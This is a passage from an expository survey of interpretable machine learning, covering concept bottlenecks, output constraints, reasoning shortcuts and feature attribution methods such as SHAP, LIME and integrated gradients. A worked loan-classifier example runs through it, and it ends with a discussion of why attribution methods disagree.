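Pinto and Paquette replaced the final layer of learned weights with a fixed calculation, because readable filters would be of limited use if that layer could add up partial matches in complicated ways. The calculation divides each filter's best match by the sum of the filter's weights, which gives 1 if every required feature is present and less if any is missing. A steep function then turns values above about 0.99 into nearly 1 and lower values into nearly 0, and the network outputs yes if the result for any filter is nearly 1. A clip with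 11 of a pattern's 12 features reaches only 0.92, so it doesn't count as a match.

The loan classifier's decisions fit this form exactly. Three filters, {D, Q}, {H, U, D} and {H, U, Q}, refuse the same six of the sixteen possible applicants as the original formula. They are also the refused applicant's sufficient reasons. An applicant who fully matches any filter is refused whatever their other features are, so no verifier is needed to prove that a matched filter is sufficient. An approval is harder to explain, because the reader has to check that every filter fails. The filters also omit the score, so they don't distinguish an applicant at 4.5 from one at 0.5.

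The data for the gaming detector came from 59 students who used an algebra tutor for a school year. An expert had labelled 10,397 clips and found gaming in 708 of them. Pinto and Paquette kept the clips with exactly five actions, which gave them 5,249 for training, 1,313 for validation and 2,170 for testing. Binary weights and a steep threshold together eventually stopped the network from learning, so they trained it in 50 rounds, resetting the empty and inaccurate filters after each and collecting the useful ones. After removing duplicates and redundant patterns, they had 210 left and used the best 132.

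| | Learned patterns | Expert patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns | 132 | 13 |
| Average active features (three-action patterns) | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| Kappa on training clips | 0.541 | 0.430 |
| Kappa on test clips | 0.319 | 0.330 |
| Precision on test clips | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Recall on test clips | 0.422 | 0.528 |

Kappa measures agreement with the expert's labels beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Precision is the share of clips flagged by the detector that show gaming, and recall is the share of gaming clips that it flags. On new clips, the learned patterns do nearly as well as the expert's and better than an earlier machine-learning model, which had a kappa of 0.218. Pinto and Paquette take this as a sign that the network did not overfit. But the network's kappa fell by 0.22 between training and testing, more than twice the drop for the expert patterns, so some of the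 learned patterns probably fit chance features of the training clips.

The network learned none of the expert patterns. Turning a learned pattern into an expert one would require changing 13.5 entries on average, and the learned patterns are much longer despite a penalty meant to keep them short. Written out, the 132 learned patterns contain about 1,600 conditions, compared with fewer than 100 in the expert's.

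Pinto and Paquette correctly say that the filters account for 100% of the network's computation, since the network has no other learned weights. A teacher who asks why the network flagged a student will still get a dozen conditions spread over three actions, with no indication of why that combination suggests gaming. A completely faithful explanation gives the conditions the network uses, but it can still be hard to understand because those conditions may not be short or sensible. Pinto and Paquette had not yet tested how hard the patterns are for people to understand. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), they describe a questionnaire that would test this by asking participants to predict the network's answers.

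The method also depends on features that people already understand. The feature "similar answer" is readable because someone designed it to be. A filter of zeros and ones over raw pixels would be just as faithful, but few people could say what it meant.

### Guarantees about the output

Some researchers leave the inside of the network alone and constrain what comes out. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, built ConstraintNet, which can locate the tip of the nose in a photograph and keep its answer inside a given region. If the region is a triangle with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃, the last layer computes

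ŷ = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃

The earlier layers determine p₁, p₂ and p₃, which are always positive and add up to 1. A weighted average of the corners lies inside the triangle, so the guarantee holds whatever the network has learned, even if its weights are random. The guarantee therefore explains little about why the network gives a particular answer.

Rules that link inputs to outputs are harder to enforce. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, trained a loan classifier on a dataset of 492 people under the rule that anyone with a salary below $5,000 and no credit history must be denied. Their method trains the earlier layers as usual and uses a constraint solver to choose the last layer's weights, so that the rule holds for every input within the features' ranges. Because the rule depends on salary and credit history, extra connections copy those two inputs straight to the last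 layer, where the solver can use them.

The classifier was right 80.0% of the time, about the same as two networks that were only penalised for breaking the rule during training. Those two also obeyed the rule on every test case, but for 0.2% of the cases in the data, a verifier could construct a similar input on which they broke it. The difference was much larger on a task of predicting household expenses, where the prediction must not exceed income. The penalised network had violations near 97% of the cases and DeepSaDe had none, though DeepSaDe took 28 hours to train and the penalised network took four minutes.

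*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) introduces the Casper layer, which changes a network's probabilities as little as it can while making the most probable answer a permitted one. Suppose a network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2, but the shape is known to be yellow. With a margin of 0.01, the layer raises yellow from 0.3 to 0.405 and lowers the leading colour from 0.5 to 0.395. When there are several related outputs, the layer processes them in order and works out which values the earlier choices still allow. In finding paths across a 30-by-30 game map, every path it produced was valid, while approximate methods produced valid paths less than 7% of the time. Valid answers can still be wrong, and the layer got 66% of Sudoku boards right.

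In the colour example, the rule explains the answer completely because it permits no other. When a rule permits several answers, Casper chooses the one to which the network gave the highest probability, and the rule does not explain why that probability was highest. Similarly, the lending rule gives a sufficient reason for denying a person with a low salary and no credit history, but it explains no other decision. Output constraints are useful for excluding a known kind of error, but they tell most applicants very little about the reasons for their decisions.

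### Predicting through named concepts

Photographs don't come with yes-or-no features like those in the tutoring data, so a concept bottleneck model learns to predict such features. One part of the network predicts a list of named concepts, such as black wings or beak shape, and a second part predicts the class, such as the species of bird, from the concepts alone. Park (2026) explains in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that a user can inspect the concepts and correct a wrong one, which may change the prediction. A lender could use the same design on bank statements, with one part predicting H, U, D and Q and the other applying the scoring formula.

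This works as an explanation only if the concept values carry no information beyond their stated meaning. Many of these models pass on probabilities instead of a plain yes or no, and the probabilities can carry extra information, a problem researchers call leakage. If the lender's network gave D a value of 0.98 for delinquent applicants from one district and 0.99 for those from another, a reader would take both numbers to mean "past delinquency", but the second part of the network could use the difference to treat the two districts differently.

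*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by accuracy. If a network does better than the best possible classifier that sees only the true concepts, the surplus must have come from other information. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the class Y when its predicted value Ĉ is more informative than its true value C:

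I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this surplus, averaged over concepts, for four designs, each trained once. It was 0.052 for the standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a design that represents each concept by a vector, and 0.108 for a probabilistic design. The difference between the standard and vector designs fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to leak more. The fourth design, an energy-based model, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only with separate evidence that the concepts affect the prediction.

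Passing on only a yes or no for each concept prevents most information leakage. Park notes that this often reduces accuracy, though in Park's experiments accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points for bird species and 1.3 points for a set of photographs with 100 classes. Park's new model also uses yes-or-no concepts, but it learns which of them tend to occur together, so correcting one updates the others. It identified 72.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 67.5% for the standard bottleneck that passes on probabilities.

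Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers have been too hostile to leakage. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a network that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless it gets information about scales some other way. He calls leakage benign when correcting the concepts still improves the predictions, and proposes training the network to predict well when all its concepts have their true values. He adds that an incomplete list can't fully explain a prediction even in a network without leakage. This is unconvincing for networks that pass on only a yes or no for each concept, since the listed concepts then determine the prediction, even if they are a poor basis for it. When information leaks, a reader of the list cannot know what else contributed. Benign leakage may suit a doctor who wants an accurate tool she can correct, but it weakens the claim that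 the concepts are the explanation.

### The right answer from the wrong concepts

A yes-or-no concept can also have the wrong meaning. This is a particular danger in neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with logical rules, because the training data often label only the final answer, so the network has to learn the concepts without labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where a network gets the answers right and obeys the rules but has its concepts wrong. Its example is a driving system with a rule to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that confuses the two will still stop whenever it should. More data of the same kind will not expose the mistake, even if they include every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the correct and confused networks make identical decisions.

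The loan classifier allows the same mistake. H and U affect the score in the same way, so a network trained to read bank statements using only the scores could swap them and still get every score right. An applicant with a long credit history and heavy card use would then read that her history was short. If the training data recorded only approvals and refusals, the network could also swap D and Q, since swapping them changes none of the sixteen decisions, even though their weights differ. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules.

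Some shortcuts are cruder. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that a network trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled with their sum can read every pair that adds up to 10 as 8 and 2, without learning to read digits. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another kind, in which the network satisfies a rule trivially. For instance, a network that never detects a pedestrian can't break the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

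As a remedy, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks to satisfy the rules while also taking into account how similar each input was to a handful of examples with labelled concepts. They report significant improvements in learning the right concepts on digit sums, a second artificial task and real driving scenes. A few labels can settle what the rules leave open, but someone has to supply them. Accurate predictions are not evidence that the concepts are right, so anyone who relies on a concept-based explanation needs to know how its builders checked the concepts.

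### Penalties for the wrong reasons

A person can also tell the network directly which features to ignore. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured a pixel's influence by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. If someone marks pixel d of image n as irrelevant, A is 1 for that pixel, and otherwise it is 0. Training then minimises the usual error plus

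λ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

where ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k for image n, the outer sum runs over images and pixels, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained in the usual way was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% on test images without squares. Penalising the gradients on the squares brought the accuracy back to that level. When nobody knows which features are misleading, they train a series of networks, penalising each for relying on the features the earlier ones had relied on most, and let an expert choose between them, a process that needed only one such step for the grey squares.

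The penalty accounts only for small changes, so it can miss a feature that matters. For an applicant with neither H nor U, the loan classifier's ReLU unit receives −1, so a slight change to either feature does not affect the score. Both gradients are zero, although adding both features would raise the score by 4.

Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, later worked out when constraints on explanations should help. People can annotate only a sample of inputs, and a network may satisfy a constraint on those inputs but break it on others. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if a network satisfies the constraint on k randomly chosen inputs, its average violation on new inputs is, with high probability, below a bound with two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many annotated inputs. The other depends on how varied the possible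 networks' violations are.

The constraint reduces the number of labelled examples needed by ruling out networks that would fit the training data for the wrong reasons. But a constraint that is too strict may also rule out all the accurate networks. The bound applies to an average, whereas DeepSaDe guarantees that its rule holds for every input. A network that has learned to ignore grey squares is also no easier to read than before, so its users still need an explanation of what it does rely on.

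### Predictions computed from their explanations

An explanation always matches the prediction if the network computes the prediction from it. The simplest design of this kind is the additive network, which computes a separate function for each feature or small group of features and adds the results. The loan classifier is an example, with one function of H and U, one of D and one of Q. A reader can plot each function and see what it contributes. When no feature appears in two functions, a verifier can find the lowest value of each function separately and add these values. This makes smallest sufficient reasons much easier to find. The drawback is that features in different groups cannot interact.

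Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use a sum of concepts instead. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. A language model chooses each word or part of a word by computing a score for every entry in its vocabulary, so each choice is a classification with a very large number of classes. In Steerling, the score ℓ for an entry y is exactly

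ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is a remainder that no concept accounts for. To supply the concepts, Madsen and colleagues extracted tags from millions of documents and condensed them into a library of over 33,000. The model's average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the design does not seem to carry a prohibitive cost.

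The arithmetic is exact, but a concept's name may not describe everything the concept encodes. Madsen and colleagues imagine a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct but its label would be incomplete, so they classify leakage as a failure of the label. Reporting the remainder is better than using an ordinary bottleneck that leaks, because the reader can at least see how much of the score the concepts leave out. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model, and the sum doesn't show how the model got from the text to the concepts.

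Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, avoid learned concepts. Their networks, called PiNets, compute

ŷ = a + Σ πᵢ(x) zᵢ

where the zᵢ are features that a person can read and the network works out a new set of coefficients πᵢ for each input x. They call the coefficients an aligned explanation, since the network builds the score from them by simple arithmetic.

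A set of numbers can be part of a network's computation without being informative. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect whether an image contained a triangle, with a coefficient for each pixel. A version with a very simple last stage was accurate, but its coefficients picked out the triangles hardly better than chance, even though they were "aligned" by the paper's definition. Lobet and Chiaromonte think the network had in effect computed its answer in the early layers and then spread it over the coefficients. A last stage that preserved the layout of the image produced much better results, and so did giving the network the correct pixels for 25 images, or 3% of the training set.

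Even informative coefficients may not be unique. With yes-or-no features, the loan classifier's term 4·ReLU(H + U − 1) equals 4 × H × U. A PiNet could compute this term with coefficients of 4U for H and zero for U, zero for H and 4H for U, or 2U for H and 2H for U. All three networks would give every applicant the same score, and each would actually compute that score from its coefficients. But the short credit history of the applicant with all four features would count for 4, 0 or 2 points, depending on which network the lender trained.

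## How a prediction is shared out among the input features

The short credit history counted for 4, 0 or 2 points in those three networks because a joint effect can be divided among features in many ways. A fixed rule for dividing it, applied to the networks' scores rather than their internal numbers, gives the same result for all three. That result is a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input feature contributed to the score. Attributions are popular partly because they are post-hoc. But many rules are possible, and the ones described here rank the refused applicant's four entries in five different orders.

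### Gradients, paths, orderings and local fits

The rule that needs the least computation is to use the gradient of the score f for each feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the features. The applicant's ReLU unit is on, so her gradients are 4 for H, 4 for U, 3 for D and 2.5 for Q. On this network, each gradient is also the number of points she would lose if that entry alone were removed. But a gradient can be 0 for a feature that matters, as it was for an applicant with neither H nor U. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is higher than at x = 0.

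The applicant's gradients add up to 13.5, but her score is 9.5 points higher than that of someone with none of the four entries. The extra 4 points come from counting the joint effect of H and U twice.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with both problems. The method needs a baseline x′, a reference input against which to measure each contribution. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way:

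IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a baseline of all zeros, the applicant's four entries rise together from 0 to 1. The ReLU unit turns on at the halfway point, so the gradient for H is 0 on the first half of the line and 4 on the second, an average of 2. The result is 2 for H, 2 for U, 3 for D and 2.5 for Q, which adds up to 9.5. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Most of the points on the line are not possible applicants, since an applicant can't have 0.3 of a delinquency, but the network still computes a score for them.

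Shapley values come from a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the name SHAP to attributions that use it. If v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, and n is the number of features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

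where the sum runs over all the sets S that leave out i. This amounts to adding the features one at a time in a random order and averaging the change that each one makes. H adds 4 points if U is already present and nothing otherwise. U comes before H in half of the orders, so H gets 2, and so does U. D always adds 3 and Q always adds 2.5. The Shapley values from the all-zero baseline are therefore the same as the integrated gradients.

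An exact calculation needs the score for every set of features, which takes 16 evaluations for the loan classifier but over a million for twenty features. For larger networks, programs estimate the values from a sample. The estimates can be poor. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP program's estimates with exact values on decision trees simple enough for exact calculation. SHAP put all the features in the right order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs.

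LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the network's scores near one input. The program makes variants of the input by removing features, such as words from a text or patches from a photograph, and runs the network on each. It then chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the squared difference between g and the network over all the variants, π gives closer variants more weight, and Ω penalises complexity. When g is a weighted sum, its weights are the attribution.

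The width of the neighbourhood can change the ranking. When a weighted sum is fitted to all sixteen variants of the loan applicant, with no penalty for complexity and every variant counting equally, the features get weights of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. These match the Shapley values, though the fitted model gives the applicant a score of 3.5 instead of 4.5. If a variant counts a ninth as much for each entry removed, H and U get 3.6 each and overtake D. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach 4, their gradient. Lundberg and Lee found the weighting for which the fit always returns the exact Shapley values. With four features, it gives a weight of 1/4 to variants with one or three of the entries and 1/8 to variants with two, and it forces the fitted model to match the network exactly when all or none are present. LIME also usually works from a random sample of variants, and *Why Should You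 Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the resulting uncertainty.

### How to remove a feature

A network needs a number for every input, so a program that removes a feature has to put another value in its place, and the replacement affects the attribution. Suppose that each of the four features is present in half of the lender's customers, independently of the others. The table compares three replacements with the gradient and the narrow local fit.

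| Rule | H | U | D | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the applicant | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Local fit, narrow neighbourhood | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3 | 2.5 | 12.7 |
| Shapley values, absent features set to 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Shapley values, absent features set to their average, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 6.75 |
| Shapley values, absent features drawn at random | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 5.75 |

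Although the applicant and the network are the same in every row, D ranks first when absent features are set to 0, third when they are set to 0.5, and joint first when they are random. The totals of the Shapley values differ because each set accounts for the gap between the applicant's score and a different baseline: the score of a blank file, the score of an imaginary average file, or the average score.

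Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score given the known features, and they treat the methods in the table's two lower rows as simplifications. Drawing absent features at random is exact if the features are independent. Replacing them with their averages is exact only if the network is also linear, and the loan classifier is not. In the average file, H and U are both 0.5, so the ReLU unit stays off, but it turns on for the quarter of customers who have both features. Using averages moves H and U ahead of D in the table.

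If the features are correlated, there is a further choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values. Suppose that past delinquencies (D) and recent inquiries (Q) always occurred together, so that anyone who knew an applicant had one could infer the other. A conditional Shapley value includes such inferences and gives D and Q 1.375 points each, although their weights differ. It would give Q half the credit for D even if the network didn't use Q. A marginal (also called interventional) Shapley value draws the absent features without regard to the known ones. It keeps D at 1.5 and Q at 1.25, but it relies on scores for applicants with a delinquency and no inquiries, who don't exist in this case.

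Researchers disagree about which version to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal version for almost every purpose because the conditional version conflates association with causation, and that Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management because the marginal version relies on inputs far from any real data. The conditional version seems clearly wrong for checking whether the network uses a forbidden feature, since it can credit a feature the network never uses.

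For images, the usual baseline has been a black picture. A dark pixel hardly differs from this baseline, so it gets almost no credit even when the network depends on it. Similarly, when an approved applicant is compared with a file of zeros, her lack of a delinquency gets exactly 0 credit, although it may be the reason for the approval. Several research groups have tried to improve integrated gradients by replacing the straight line with a curved path through realistic images made by a generative model. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) points out that these methods change the baseline as well as the path. The baseline determines the total to be explained, while the path only moves credit between features, and only where features interact. In the paper's experiments, averaging over straight lines from random noise did better than the curved paths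 on most measures.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that an attribution is meaningful only together with the choices behind it. Comparing the applicant's file with a blank one is reasonable if she wants to know what the entries on her file added. It is less useful if she wants to know why the lender approved her neighbour, who also has high card use but none of the other three entries. With the neighbour as the baseline, H gets 4 points and U gets none.

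### What the axioms settle

Researchers often defend an attribution method by listing axioms, properties that any reasonable division of credit should have. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. Symmetry requires equal credit for two features if they have the same values and swapping them never changes the score. The dummy axiom requires zero credit for a feature that never affects the score. Implementation invariance requires the same attributions for two networks that give the same scores on every input. Linearity requires the attribution for a sum of two functions to be the sum of their attributions.

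On the loan classifier, these axioms allow only one way to share out the score once the baseline and the way of removing features are fixed. With absent features set to 0, the score above the baseline is the sum of three parts, which are 4 points if H and U are both present, 3 points for D and 2.5 for Q. The dummy axiom gives D and Q nothing from the first part. Completeness requires H and U to share all 4 points, and symmetry gives them 2 each. Linearity then allows each feature's shares of the three parts to be added. Shapley's proof, which Sarpong and Commey summarise, works the same way, because any function v that is zero for the empty set is a weighted sum of parts like these.

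Integrated gradients have a uniqueness theorem too. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight line always respects symmetry. Shapley values average over many paths and satisfy the same axioms, so integrated gradients are not the only acceptable method. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller along the whole path. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

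The axioms rule out some methods. The gradient fails completeness, as the applicant's 13.5 points show. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer, break implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that this is objectionable because the attribution may then carry information about the network's architecture. That is a fault for the applicant, but the developer may want this information. Like sufficient reasons, attributions that obey implementation invariance cannot reveal the unit that combines H with U.

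### Credit for the decision instead of the score

The attributions so far divide up the score, but the applicant received a decision. The sufficient reasons for her refusal offer another way to assign credit. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) proposes giving each feature the share of sufficient reasons that contain it. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, write this as

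FFA(i) = (number of sufficient reasons that contain i) / (number of sufficient reasons)

The applicant's reasons are {D, Q}, {H, U, D} and {H, U, Q}. Each feature appears in two of the three, so all four score 2/3. A weighted variant gives every reason the same weight and divides that weight equally among the features in the reason. D and Q then score 5/18 each, and H and U score 4/18 each, because D and Q appear together in a reason that contains only two features. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) shows that these two measures are the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices, which political scientists use to measure voting power.

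Cuartas Granada and colleagues call the simple share an unbiased measure of influence. It avoids favouring whichever reason an algorithm finds first, but counting every reason equally is still a choice, as the weighted variant shows. Nor do the equal shares of two thirds mean that the four entries added equally to the score.

Huang and Marques-Silva use sufficient reasons to argue that Shapley values are unfit for explanation. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in none of the prediction's sufficient reasons. In one example, a classifier returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 1), it returns 0. The values of x₁ and x₂ together force this result and are its only sufficient reason, so x₃ is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley value of x₃, with absent features drawn at random, is 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant but its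 Shapley value is 0.

Later papers contain worse cases. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an irrelevant feature of a decision tree has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in classifiers with any number of yes-or-no features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that such failures also occur for functions whose output can change only at a limited rate.

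The calculations are correct, but whether they count against Shapley values depends on what a reader expects those values to show. In the three-feature example, x₃ has no effect while x₁ is 1. It gets credit because the Shapley calculation also averages over inputs where x₁ is 0, and x₃ decides the result for those inputs. Similarly, for a loan applicant with D and Q but neither H nor U, {D, Q} is the only sufficient reason for the refusal, so H is irrelevant. With absent features drawn at random, H still gets −0.5, which correctly reflects that people without a short history have lower scores on average. "Irrelevant" here means unnecessary for guaranteeing this decision, and such a feature can still affect the score. The objection succeeds against anyone who treats a Shapley ranking as a list of what the decision depended on, which is how many people would naturally read it.

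Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep Shapley's formula but change the function v to which it applies. They first show how the usual choice of v goes wrong, using a model with two yes-or-no features that returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone therefore determines the output. Fixing it raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if the second feature is unknown, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if the second is already fixed. These changes cancel, so the first feature gets a score of 0 and the second gets 1/4.

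Their replacement sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. For the original applicant, each entry's share is the probability that it completes a sufficient set when her entries are added in a random order. D and Q get 1/3 each, and H and U get 1/6 each. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this definition a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. However, the definition discards all information about the size of the score. D and Q tie, although D adds more points, because exchanging them changes none of the sixteen decisions.

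The new values can also be much harder to compute. For some logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, but computing the new ones is NP-hard. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also propose a change that takes less computation, which replaces the network's score with 1 if the class stays the same and 0 if it changes. On six small decision trees, the SHAP program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified program never did. The change isn't guaranteed to prevent such misrankings, because the known counterexamples include classifiers that already output only 0 or 1.

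### What a reader can infer from an attribution

Suppose a second lender uses the score 2H + 2U + 3D + 2.5Q − 5. The applicant scores 4.5 there too, and her Shapley values and integrated gradients from the all-zero baseline are the same as at the first lender. But if she pays down her cards, her score falls by 2 at the second lender and by 4 at the first. She can't tell from the attributions which drop to expect.

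Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for networks with continuous inputs. They imagine a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about a feature, such as that raising it slightly would raise the score or would lower it. For a test that uses only the attribution, specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients,

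specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin does equally well.

The proof requires part of the baseline to lie outside the small region the user cares about. If a function depends on only one feature, completeness and linearity force that feature's attribution to equal the score at the input minus the average score over the baseline. The function can rise or fall near the input and still have any chosen attribution, because its values further away can be adjusted to give the baseline average needed. A function made of straight segments is enough for this, and a ReLU network can reproduce it exactly. Two networks can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and have the same attribution.

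The theorem shows that a method's satisfying a small set of reasonable axioms does not entitle the user to conclusions about what happens when a feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis that contains such a conclusion, in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as identifying eligibility criteria with no effect on patients' overall survival. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy all the axioms at once, which is not quite right, because integrated gradients satisfy them.

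The theorem concerns the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that it leaves open whether training produces such awkward functions. They therefore also run experiments on trained networks and analyse a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x, where a is random. Even for these functions, under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 does not match the direction of the function at least a quarter of the time. The gradient does better for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the network on the changed inputs, and the applicant could learn more from one recalculated score than from her Shapley values.

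*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that single-feature attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups of features. For the applicant, a grouped list could give 4 points to H and U together, 3 to D and 2.5 to Q. These points add up to 9.5 and, unlike those in the ordinary list, distinguish the first lender from the second.

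Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how much an explanation adds to what the reader already knows. They start with the functions the reader considers possible and keep those that agree with the known prediction. The explanation then rules out some of these. It counts as informative if, for at least some random samples of other inputs, the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of predictions than were possible before the explanation. This standard is easy to meet, since excluding a single pattern is enough.

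Many methods still fail to meet this standard. A gradient is uninformative if the reader knows only that the function is differentiable, because a tiny wiggle in the function at the input can produce any gradient there without changing the sampled predictions. This is true even if the function is known to be almost linear. Shapley values depend on more distant inputs, but for a decision tree with continuous features, they depend only on the average score and on inputs that share at least one exact value with the input being explained. A random sample almost never contains such inputs, so a deep enough tree can put each sampled point in its own tiny region and give it any prediction without changing the Shapley values.

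The same methods become informative once the reader knows that the function is simple. Gradients are informative if the reader knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change, and Shapley values of a tree are informative if the reader knows a limit on its depth. A rule that guarantees the class throughout a region, as some proofs of sufficiency do, is informative for trees of any depth, but a rule that is right only 99% of the time is not. Günther and colleagues present these results as support for a conjecture that a function has useful local explanations everywhere only if it is simple.

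However, their theorems depend on both the function and what the reader can rule out beforehand. They also count possible functions regardless of how probable each one is. A reader with good reason to think that training rarely produces wild functions may learn something from a gradient, but that reason has to come from outside the explanation. A lender could supply part of it by publishing a proved limit on how quickly the score can change, or a fact about the network's structure. If the applicant learns that H and U add points only when they occur together, she can correctly interpret her attribution of 2 and 2 to mean that removing either one would lower her score by 4, and removing both would lower it no further.

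## How feature scores are tested, and why the tests disagree

If the refused applicant asks which two entries mattered most, the gradient gives H and U, while Shapley values measured from a blank file give D and Q. Both calculations are correct. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that such conflicts are common in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed at American technology and finance companies, 22 almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them compared which features came top, in what order and with what sign, and ignored differences in the numbers because LIME's weights and Shapley values measure different things.

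Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by k. It is 0 for the loan applicant's two top-2 lists. The rank correlation between the full lists is −0.78, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation in Krishna's experiments, which covered six methods and four tasks, was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

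To replace such rules, researchers have devised numerical tests of whether an attribution is faithful. The tests often disagree too.

### Removing features and keeping them

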